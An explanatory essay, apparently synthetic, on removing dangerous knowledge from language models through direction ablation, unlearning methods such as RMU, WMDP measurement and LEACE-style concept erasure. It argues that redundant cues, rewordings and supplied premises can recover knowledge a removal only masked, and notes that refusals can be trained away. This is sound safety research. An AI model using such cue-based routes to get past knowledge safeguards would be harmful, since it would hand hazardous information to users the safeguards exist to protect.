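# Redundant input cues and the limits of removing a single dangerous-knowledge direction

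## How a language model holds knowledge, and what it means to remove it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. In learning to predict billions of pages, it picks up facts from them, such as which city is the capital of Peru, how a cell copies its DNA, and which programming mistakes leave a server open to attack. Some of those facts could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. A developer who wants to remove such knowledge from a finished model can train it further until it stops producing the hazardous answers, or find a pattern of internal activity that carries the hazardous material and delete that pattern every time the model runs. If the model then fails a test on the material, it may lack the information, or it may still be able to recover it from hints in the question, related facts that nobody removed, or other parts of the model.

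### Activations and the residual stream

A language model stores what it learns in its weights, billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers questions. The model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. These temporary vectors are called activations. The model revises them in a series of steps called layers, and a large model has several dozen.

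Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, write the arithmetic of layer $l$ in two lines, for the token at position $i$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention part of each layer brings in information from the tokens up to and including the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then works on each token separately. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector is a running total of the layers' contributions. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes it as a "shared communication channel" that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

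The information a model uses to recall a fact is spread across its layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) summarizes earlier studies of this recall process. In those studies, information about the subject of a statement is strongest in early layers, information about its object is strongest in early to middle layers, and the last token of the prompt becomes important only in middle to late layers.

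### Concepts as directions

You can picture a vector as an arrow. Much research on the insides of language models relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in which the arrow can point. Under this hypothesis, the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations over many examples that have some property and subtract the average over examples that lack it.

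There is decent evidence that directions found by such methods matter to what a model does. Yu and colleagues had five models answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". In all five, deleting a single direction switched at least 98.6% of the correct answers. But that direction tracks whether a statement is true, not facts about the Eiffel Tower in particular, so the model may well have kept the tower's location while losing the ability to report on it. A field such as virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and the experiment doesn't imply that they share a direction.

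### Direction ablation

Deleting a direction, or direction ablation, means subtracting from an activation whatever part of it lies along that direction. If $x$ is the activation and $u$ is a vector of length one pointing along the direction, the new activation is

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

For an activation with only two numbers, $x = (5, 5)$, and the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product $u \cdot x$ is $3 + 4 = 7$. Removing the part of $x$ along $u$ means subtracting $7u = (4.2, 5.6)$, which leaves $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product $u \cdot x'$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so a later layer that reads along $u$ will get zero, whatever the prompt was. Everything at right angles to $u$ is unchanged. In a real model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a common width, the operation removes one dimension and leaves 4,095.

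Subtracting a direction at one layer is usually not enough, because later layers keep adding to the stream and can write the deleted component back in. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore used layer 40 of an 80-layer model to estimate a direction for a response pattern it calls derailing, then subtracted that direction at all 80 layers. The model derailed on 21 of 50 test items before the subtraction and on 9 after it. With the halves of the data swapped, the count fell from 23 to 5. Subtracting a random direction changed the wording of most answers but preserved the derailing.

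A random direction is a sensible control because it is very likely to be nearly orthogonal to the concept direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, prove that a random unit vector in a space of $d$ dimensions has a dot product of at most $\epsilon$ with any given concept direction, with probability at least $1 - 2\exp(-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2)$. For 4,096 dimensions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the chance of an exception is below one in a hundred million. Deleting a random direction should therefore barely affect the concept, and a drop that appears only with the chosen direction is evidence that the direction matters. The 9 and 5 items that still derailed are harder to interpret. The experimenters' estimate of the direction may have been a little off, or the behavior may have another route through the network, and the ablation result is consistent with both explanations.

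### Four things that people call removal

Suppose a developer wants a model not to know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. "Removing" the fact could mean several different things.

The developer could ablate a direction at run time. This leaves the weights, and whatever they store, unchanged, so anyone who controls the software can skip that step and recover the original model.

Unlearning changes a model's weights. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) says that, by the classical standard, the treated model should behave like one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Comparing the two would settle most arguments about whether a fact is gone, but for large models the second almost never exists because retraining is too expensive. Researchers instead check that the treated model no longer reproduces the unwanted material and still does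 well on everything else. What remains after unlearning is therefore an open question in each case. Related facts stay, because keeping them is part of the goal, but the target fact may also stay in a form that ordinary questions don't reach.

A third approach is to filter the training data so that the model never reads that the tower is in Paris. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known attempt to do this for hazardous biology. The model then has no stored fact to suppress, except what the filter missed, but it still learns all the harmless facts related to the missing one. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

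Finally, the developer could train the model to refuse questions about the tower, but this leaves the most knowledge in place. O'Brien points out in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the unsafe knowledge remains in the weights, and that people with access to the weights can easily remove the refusals by further training. Testing for SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how loosely refusal and knowledge are linked. Outside testers examined OpenAI's model with its separate biology classifiers switched off. An early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The testers still rated GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable across their benchmarks.

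Unlearning is not always clearly distinct from refusal. In *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) change a model's weights so that prompts about the unwanted material produce activations like those the model has when it cannot answer. The model then appears not to know the material, but if a different prompt can still elicit it, the knowledge was not removed.

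### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods need a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, which contains text on which the model should perform as before. The training loss has one term for each set and a coefficient that balances the two terms.

Gradient-based unlearning works on the model's output. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make each next token of a text more likely. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of that update, so the text of the forget set becomes less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a milder variant that uses a reference model to limit how far the weights move. Qiu and colleagues note that simple methods of this kind often damage the model's general ability, because much of the wording in any hazardous text is unrelated to the hazard.

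Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it with a loss that, leaving out the averaging over tokens, reads

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,r \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2$$

where $M(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for token $t$, $r$ is a random vector that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term drives activations on forget-set text toward a large, meaningless vector that later layers struggle to process, and the second holds activations on retain-set text where they were.

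RMU is easy to confuse with direction ablation because both involve a single vector. Ablation subtracts a direction that represents something, while RMU changes the model's weights to push activations toward a direction with no meaning. Li and colleagues updated only three layers, and they concede that RMU may obscure the knowledge more than it unlearns it.

### Measuring removal with WMDP

The usual test of knowledge removal is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%. *ICCU* (2026) gives the breakdown as 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The benchmark is a proxy because experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge and threw out anything they considered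 sensitive. To check whether removal has damaged other knowledge, researchers usually also run MMLU, a general exam in the same format that covers 57 subjects.

Li and colleagues built the forget set from PubMed biology papers and GitHub cybersecurity documents, not from the questions. They left out chemistry because they doubted that removing it would justify the harm to the model's general abilities. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.0% to 28.2%. Average MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it fell steeply in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forget set. The general Wikipedia text in the retain set contained little that could help the training process separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

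Zephyr-7B's score of 31.2% after RMU is better than chance, since random guessing on 1,273 questions would score within about 2.4 points of 25% nineteen times out of twenty. If a model's answers come either from stored knowledge or from blind guessing, Zephyr-7B had the knowledge to answer about 52% of the biology questions before RMU and about 8% afterwards. Li and colleagues had two further grounds for thinking this large reduction was real. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations picked out the right answers only slightly more often than chance. In a test on just two questions, an automated search for adversarial prompts jailbroke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500.

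However, RMU does not work well on every model. Atil and colleagues applied it to four small open models and measured the results with a score that combines forgetting and retained ability, where higher is better. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B but barely changed on Llama, Qwen and Olmo models of similar size.

A more basic problem is that a model can score near 25% even when its weights are unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirected Zephyr-7B's activations at run time without changing its weights, so everything the model had stored was still there. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions nevertheless fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and the MMLU score fell by less than a point.

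Dang and colleagues give another reason for caution. They trained Zephyr-7B to remove the component of its activations on forget-set text along a truthfulness direction, which isn't specific to pathogens or hacking. WMDP accuracy still fell from 54.4% to 32.9%, compared with 50.2% when they used a random direction. MMLU fell by 6.4 points, so part of the drop is probably general damage to the way the model answers questions. The random-direction control can also have a larger effect than the geometry suggests it should, since ablating a random direction in a companion experiment on sentiment lowered WMDP accuracy to 37.7%.

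Developers' own documents describe safeguards that mostly control access to a model's knowledge rather than remove it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, lists trust-based access, model behavior and system safeguards, and specific biological and chemical safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "safe completions" and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. If developers are also to rely on removal, it has to work when prompts contain more information than a benchmark question. Suppose a developer has treated a model so that it does no better than chance when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. A user then mentions that the tower stands beside the Seine, that it was built for the 1889 world's fair, and that the Louvre is a few kilometers away. Each of these is a cue,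 a part of the prompt from which the model might infer the answer, and any one might be enough. The developer needs to know whether performance stays low when the prompt includes such cues.

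## Four kinds of redundancy, and the argument that one removal is not enough

Whether such hints restore the answer depends on how much each one reveals and how much they overlap. Suppose a prompt describes a city without naming it, and the four candidates, Paris, London, Rome and Cairo, are equally likely at first. The prompt could mention the Seine or a 330-meter iron lattice tower. Either is enough to identify Paris, so a model that has one gains nothing from the other.

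### What makes cues redundant

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely candidates amount to two bits, because two yes-or-no questions settle which one it is. Write $H(Z)$ for the uncertainty about the target $Z$ before any cue, and $H(Z \mid C)$ for what remains once the model has the cue $C$. Two cues are redundant for $Z$ when

$$H(Z \mid C_1) \approx H(Z \mid C_2) \approx H(Z \mid C_1, C_2) < H(Z)$$

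For the river and the tower, the first three quantities are all zero. The inequality at the end excludes useless cues. Without it, the day of the week and the price of bread would count as redundant, since they don't narrow down the city either separately or together.

Cues can be redundant without identifying the answer. If two remarks each place the city in Europe, either one leaves three candidates, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and so do both together. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a stricter condition, that each observation must leave almost no uncertainty about the shared variable. Its example is a bicycle's color, which you can work out from any small patch of a picture of the bicycle.

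Two cues can also carry the same amount of information without being redundant. If one hint narrows the answer to Paris or London and another narrows it to Paris or Rome, each leaves one bit of uncertainty, but together they leave none. Williams and Beer (2010) warn about this case in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, where they note that two sources can supply equal amounts of information on average while being informative about different outcomes. The definition includes the uncertainty given both cues to rule this case out.

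### Cues that need each other, and cues that add up

Some cues are informative only in combination. Suppose the city is either Paris or Rome. One card has "red" written on it, and a second card lists which color stands for which city, with the code chosen by a coin toss. Either card alone leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the city, but the two together identify it. Williams and Beer use the same structure, the exclusive-OR function, as their standard example of this kind of information.

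Distances to other cities are a milder example. A distance of about 17,000 km from Sydney fits both Paris and London, so telling them apart requires a second distance.

Cues that need each other form a logical AND, and redundant cues form a logical OR. A developer who wants to suppress the answer has a much easier job with an AND, because blocking any one cue is enough, whereas with an OR the developer has to block every cue.

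Many real hints are neither. Suppose the choice is again between Paris and Rome, and the prompt contains weak hints about the weather, the food and the street lamps. Each hint points to the right city 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the model goes with the majority. With three hints, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

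With five hints, the probabilities of five, four and three correct hints add up to $0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837$. So accuracy is 70% with one hint, 78.4% with three and 83.7% with five. These hints don't meet the definition of redundancy, since one leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty and two leave 0.78. But they still make information harder to remove, because blocking two of the five lowers the model's accuracy by only about five points. These results depend heavily on the hints being independent. If all five came from one unreliable guidebook, they would be right or wrong together, and five would be no better than one.

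Some evidence suggests that language models add up the cues in a prompt, with diminishing returns. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers typical of a persona, and also pushed its activations along a single direction associated with that persona. A simple formula predicted the model's next answer on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. In the formula, the push sets the starting log-odds, and each example adds to them by less than the one before. The experiments tested personas rather than facts, so it is a guess that deleting a knowledge direction would also only lower the starting log-odds. If it does, enough cues could make up the difference.

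### Where the redundancy can lie

So far the redundancy has been in the input, because the prompt mentions both the river and the tower. A model can also hold the same information more than once internally, even when the prompt contains only one cue.

Activations can contain redundant information. Suppose the first and second numbers in an activation are both positive for Paris and both negative for Rome. Setting the first number to zero then doesn't affect a later layer that uses only the second.

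The computation can also be redundant, when several routes through the network lead to the same output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found one route that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another that goes directly from Dallas to Austin. When either of two routes is enough to produce the output, removing one has little effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate.

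Routes that are too weak individually can also add up to the right answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". Some components respond to the tower and boost words connected with it, such as "Paris", "iron" and "France". Others respond to the word "country" and boost the names of countries in general. "France" gets support from both groups, so it has the highest total, although most of the components couldn't produce the right answer alone.

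Finally, stored facts can be redundant. A model that no longer links the Eiffel Tower to Paris may still have stored that the tower overlooks the French capital and that the French capital is Paris. The model could use those two facts to infer the one the developer removed.

There can be many supporting facts, each revealing little on its own. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with meaningless names, with about 5,000 statements for each place. One of the five, "City 50337", was Paris, but no statement said so, and the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away. The trained model correctly answered questions about the five places, such as which country they were in or what people ate there, more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses, even though the prompt contained no distances.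 Deleting every sentence that states a fact may therefore not keep a model from learning it.

Redundancy in one of these places doesn't imply redundancy in another. A dozen cues in a prompt might all activate one internal representation of Paris, so the developer would have only one target. Or one cue might activate several routes through the model.

### Stating, reminding and inferring

Suppose the model that was treated to forget the Eiffel Tower's location fails the plain question but answers "Paris" to a longer prompt. Whether the removal failed depends on what the longer prompt contained.

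The prompt may already contain the answer. If it opens with "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the model can answer by copying a word, even if it has no stored knowledge of the tower.

The prompt may instead have helped the model retrieve something it still stores. Asking the question in French, or as a sentence with a blank to fill in, gives no new information about where the tower is. If the model now answers correctly more often than guessing would explain, the answer must have come from its weights.

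Or the prompt may have supplied premises, such as that the tower is a short boat ride from the Louvre. A model can then infer the tower's location from the Louvre's, which the developer never meant to remove. This would work even if the model's training data never mentioned the tower.

A correct answer shows that the removal failed only when the prompt is a reminder, which merely rewords the question. A reference model never trained on the fact would do no better than guessing on that prompt, but it would succeed if the prompt stated the answer or gave sufficient premises. An experiment that adds hints to prompts needs this comparison, because a rise in accuracy could otherwise mean either that the fact was still in the model or that the hints were enough to answer the question.

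You can't always tell from a hint's wording which kind it is. "The tower was built for the 1889 world's fair" looks like a reminder, but a model that has kept the fact that Paris hosted the fair can deduce the answer from it. Usually there is no never-trained model to compare with, and in that case the safest prompts for testing removal are rewordings that add no information.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use the same distinction to argue that unlearning is not enough, and that developers also need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. In their illustration, a model knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if a developer deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, so a user can describe a tiger in those terms and have the model reason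 about it. No unlearning method can prevent this, because the description works even on a model that never saw a tiger.

The argument seems right, but it rests on examples, not experiments. It also leaves open how much work the user has to do. A user can describe a tiger in one sentence, but describing an entire technical field could require most of the knowledge they hoped to get.

### The argument in four premises

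The case against relying on one removal concerns a model that still holds some of the target information. It goes like this:

1. The model can infer the target from any of several cues.
2. The developer fitted the removal on text where only some of those cues, or only one combination of them, appeared.
3. The other cues reach the output by routes that the removal leaves alone.
4. The model can still use the information that those cues carry.

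If all four premises are true, the removal works on prompts like those the developer fitted it on and less well on others. For example, a developer might estimate a direction from questions that name the Eiffel Tower, then ablate it. A prompt that mentions only the Seine might still elicit the knowledge. But each premise could be false for a particular model and fact, and each faces a serious objection.

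**Premise 1.** Many facts can't be inferred from other cues. No description of the Paris skyline implies the number of rivets in the Eiffel Tower, and hazardous knowledge may well include details of this sort. Even where cues do imply the answer, a model may fail to infer it. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify unnamed cities when up to 200 of the training statements were put in its prompt instead of being used for training. This second objection is weaker for current models, because GPT-3.5 was already old in 2024 and wasn't allowed to reason in writing before it answered, as current models routinely do. The statements also gave distances, which have to be combined and so are harder to use than a river or a tower.

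The premise is easy to check before removing anything, by giving the untreated model each cue by itself, with no other way to get the answer. If the model does no better than guessing, the premise is false for that fact.

**Premise 2.** There is good evidence that a narrow fit gives a narrow result. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to make Llama3-8B forget 200 famous people. One method used question-and-answer pairs to train the model to respond with something like "I don't know". The probability of the correct answer fell by 58% on similar questions, by 34% on fill-in-the-blank prompts, and by less than 6% on multiple-choice questions. Part of the gap for multiple choice is unavoidable, because a model that knows nothing still puts some probability on the right letter. But the probability fell only from 71.5% to 67.4%, which is still far above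 what such a model would give. These prompts are close to pure rewordings, so they are reminders in the terms used above, and they show that the knowledge was still there.

Training a model to say "I don't know" is close to training it to refuse, so this result may not be surprising. But gradient ascent on ordinary text had a similar weakness. It cut the probability of the correct answer by 42% on plain questions, but by only 15% when the model had to spell out the same answers character by character.

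In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found the same pattern with claims from research papers. They wrote two sets of differently phrased questions about the same claims and applied unlearning to one set. In a typical run on computer science papers, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the other set.

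The obvious reply is that the developer should use a better forget set. RMU was fitted on whole biology papers, which contain many more phrasings and cues than a list of questions, so Premise 2 is weaker against RMU than against the methods just described. An inventory of the forget set would refute the premise if it showed that the set contained every relevant cue, both alone and in combination. Such an inventory is feasible for the location of a tower, but it's hard to see how anyone could complete one for virology.

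Training a model to forget a narrow set of questions can also cause broader forgetting, as Paul and colleagues report for some runs. When they updated all the weights of Llama-3-8B on one set of questions about medical papers, accuracy fell from 72% to 27% on that set and from 56% to 15% on the other. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 65% to 47%, so the model may have become worse at answering questions in general. That can't fully explain the result, because its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, hardly changed.

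**Premise 3** is the most vulnerable part of the argument. The river, the tower and the distances may all activate one internal representation of Paris, and all of the model's output about the city may depend on it. Deleting that representation would then stop every cue from working, including ones the developer never thought of.

A theorem by Wentworth and Lorell gives this idea some support. Suppose that several observations are independent of one another once you know some variable $\Lambda$, and that each observation alone determines $Z$. Then $\Lambda$ must also determine $Z$. In the example, any internal summary that accounts for everything the river and the tower have in common must contain the identity of the city. An approximate version of the theorem covers imperfect cues. But the theorem doesn't specify the geometry of the summary, which could be spread over hundreds of directions.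 It also doesn't imply that a model forms such a summary or uses it to answer.

Experiments suggest that models sometimes form shared representations. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity representing Texas with activity representing California, taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step controlled the output despite the shortcut. They caution that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Anthropic also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features (internal patterns that represent concepts) between languages as a smaller model does. If this sharing continues to increase with model size, premise 3 will become less plausible for larger models.

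*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports the result most favorable to removal. It examined how five models represent different mentions of the same person, place or team, such as "Obama" and "Barack Obama". Mentions of one entity formed clusters, most clearly in the early layers. In Llama-2-7B, 20 of the 4,096 dimensions separated the entities almost as well as the full set, with a score of 0.90 out of 1. If a city's identity takes up so few dimensions, a developer could plausibly find and delete it.

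There are two problems with relying on this. First, twenty dimensions means twenty directions rather than one, and they distinguish many entities, so deleting them would damage knowledge of far more than one city. Second, the cues in the study were names, and the score fell to about 0.5 when two names for the same thing had few letters in common, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia and its other name, Taugrés. A description without a name is presumably harder still.

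*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested such descriptions on three small models, using 200 everyday objects. After a model read a description, its activations resembled those for the object's name more than those for ten comparable names. Copying the activations for the whole description into another prompt also made the name more likely. Copying the activation at a single position halfway through the network had only a weak effect, and another method of reading out the name did barely better than chance. So descriptions seem to move the models' activations toward the name, but the information isn't neatly collected at one point.

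Ye and colleagues applied the idea of convergence by making a small edit to one layer instead of training on a forget set. The edit redirects the model's representation of one person to that of another, so that "Stephen King" is processed as "Donald Trump". It is rank-one, meaning that it responds to one pattern of activity by adding one vector. On Llama3-8B, the probability of the correct answer fell by 71% on plain questions, 60% on fill-in-the-blank questions, 25% on multiple choice and 29% on answers spelled out by character. The edit outperformed every conventional method they tried on all four formats and did less damage to knowledge of other people. Because it responds to activity at the last token of the person's name, there is little reason to expect it to work on a question that describes King without naming him.

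Premise 3 would be refuted if a removal fitted on prompts that mention only the river lowered accuracy just as much on prompts that mention only the tower or only the distances, while leaving the model's other abilities intact. That result would show that the cues share a route and that the removal has blocked it.

**Premise 4.** Information can survive inside a network without affecting its output, so a removal can work without eliminating every trace. A classifier trained on activations may detect the city even if no later layer uses the signal. Chughtai and colleagues' additive account of recall also supports this premise. If most of the components they identified are too weak to produce the answer alone, removing one strong component may leave the rest too weak to produce it together.

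But a faint trace may be enough if the prompt adds a good hint. In the majority-vote example, a model left with a single 70% cue reaches 78.4% accuracy if the prompt supplies two more. A tester could check for this by adding cues one at a time and comparing the treated model with the untreated one. If the untreated model improves with each cue and the treated model stays at chance, the information is no longer usable and premise 4 is false. If the treated model improves, the result is harder to interpret, because a model never trained on the information might improve just as much from the same cues.

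## What erasing a concept from a representation guarantees

The case against a single removal depends on its second premise, that the developer fits the removal to some cues and misses others. Researchers studying concept erasure have worked out much of the relevant mathematics. They start with activations and a label for each, such as whether the prompt is about Paris or Rome, and edit the activations so that a specified class of predictors can't recover the label. Most of the theory concerns linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The original aim was often fairness, for example by hiding an applicant's gender from a program that screens résumés, but the results apply to any labeled property.

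### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection. First, train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Second, delete the direction along which it reads the activations, so that it gives every example the same score. Then train a new classifier on what is left and repeat, until a new classifier can do no better than chance. If $P_k$ is the deletion in round $k$, the edited activation is

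$$x' = P_m \cdots P_1 P_0\, x$$

The method repeats the deletion because a second classifier can often still beat chance after the first round. Ravfogel and colleagues explain this by saying that several directions can each partly capture a concept, which sounds a lot like redundancy. The number of rounds can get large. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used 20 rounds to try to erase parts of speech (18 labels, such as noun and verb) from one layer of BERT, an older language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. This removed 360 of those dimensions, but a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common label.

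But removing a concept can take several rounds even when the model holds only one copy of it. Suppose an activation is $(s+n,\ n)$, where $s$ carries the concept and $n$ is unrelated. The best linear predictor of $s$ subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. Deleting that direction leaves only the part of the activation along $(1,1)$, which is proportional to $s+2n$ and still gives a noisy reading of $s$. A second round deletes that part too, which leaves nothing of $s$ or $n$. Setting the first number to zero would have removed $s$ in one step and kept $n$, so the direction that best predicts a concept isn't generally the right one to delete.

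Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, turn this example into a theorem. Rewriting an activation in new coordinates, without losing any information, raises the number of rounds from one to two, although the concept stays one-dimensional. In another construction, a two-dimensional concept needs two single-direction deletions in some coordinates and eight in others. So the number of rounds depends on the coordinates and the procedure as well as on the concept. If a published number of directions for a concept in a language model comes from such a count, it needs the same caution.

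The classifier can also use the wrong features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study concepts that are correlated with another task, as an author's gender might be with a tweet's sentiment. They prove that a classifier can rely on the task's features even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. This happens if the task's features help separate the few examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the gap between the classes. The first deletion then mixes the two sets of features, and enough rounds of deletion can shrink the whole activation to zero. In their experiments, the deletions removed more of the task's features as the correlation rose, and eventually reduced the task classifier's accuracy to chance.

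### LEACE and linear guardedness

A better approach is to delete a single direction, the difference between the average activations of the two classes. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that this prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection did, and disturbed the rest of the space less. Nullspace projection scored better on one test of bias, although they doubt that it removed anything subtler.

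Belrose and colleagues explain why one direction can be enough. Let $Z$ be 1 for Paris and 0 for Rome, and let $X'$ be the edited activation. $X'$ linearly guards $Z$ if no linear predictor that reads $X'$ achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The definition covers every convex loss, a family that includes the log loss used to train most classifiers. They prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to either of two simpler conditions:

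$$\mathbb{E}[X' \mid Z=1] = \mathbb{E}[X' \mid Z=0] \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{Cov}(X', Z) = 0$$

In words, the two classes have the same average activation, or equivalently no number in the activation is correlated with the concept.

If two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output for the class's average activation. With a convex loss, replacing each output in a class with that average can't increase the total loss. If the class averages are equal, every example then gets the same output, so the predictor does no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, giving a little weight to the difference lowers the log loss below that of the best constant guess.

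This result undermines the naive version of the redundancy argument, because it holds however many cues there are. Suppose a hundred cues each encode the city in a separate coordinate, so the activation contains a hundred noisy copies of the answer. The difference between the class averages is still one vector, with a hundred entries. Deleting that direction makes the averages equal, and then no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on the data used for fitting, even if it combines all hundred coordinates.

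The number of directions that must be erased depends on how many values the concept can take. A concept with $k$ values needs at most $k-1$ directions. LEACE erased the 18 parts of speech with 17 dimensions, whereas nullspace projection had used 360. One direction is therefore enough to hide whether a text is about virology, but hiding which of a thousand proteins answers a question could take 999 directions.

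Many edits make the averages equal, including one that replaces every activation with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (plus a constant shift) that does so while changing the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

$$x' = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ "whitens" the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between the activation and the concept, $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies along that covariance, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. For a two-valued concept the formula becomes easier to read. Write $\delta$ for $\text{Cov}(X,Z)$, $\mu$ for the average activation and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the activations, which I will take to be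 invertible:

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction is a single number that estimates how much of the concept the activation contains, and the edit subtracts that amount along $\delta$. LEACE can therefore estimate the concept along one direction and subtract it along another. In the example of $(s+n,\ n)$, it estimates $s$ by subtracting the second number from the first, then removes $s$ from the first number only, which leaves $(n,\ n)$. Ordinary direction ablation along $\delta$ would leave $(0,\ n)$, which changes the activation more than necessary.

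In practice, erasing a concept can have little effect on other tasks. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, and the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The average gap between how often the classifier recognized men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations.

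### Two cues and one eraser

The guarantee holds for the data the developer used to fit the eraser, and redundant cues can make those data misleading. As a made-up example, suppose coordinate $a$ holds what a model infers about the city from a river in the prompt, and coordinate $b$ holds what it infers from a landmark. Let $z$ be $1$ for Paris and $-1$ for Rome, with both equally common. The activation $(a, b)$ is $(z, 0)$ for a prompt that mentions only a river, $(0, z)$ for one that mentions only a landmark, and $(z, z)$ for one that mentions both.

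An eraser fitted to river prompts deletes $a$, because the class averages for those prompts differ along $(1,0)$. It works perfectly on river prompts, but a landmark prompt still gives $(0,z)$.

Now suppose the developer uses prompts that mention both, which seems more thorough. The averages differ along $(1,1)$, and deleting that direction turns $(z,z)$ into $(0,0)$. But a user may mention only the river. The part of $(z,0)$ along $(1,1)$ is $(z/2, z/2)$, and subtracting it leaves

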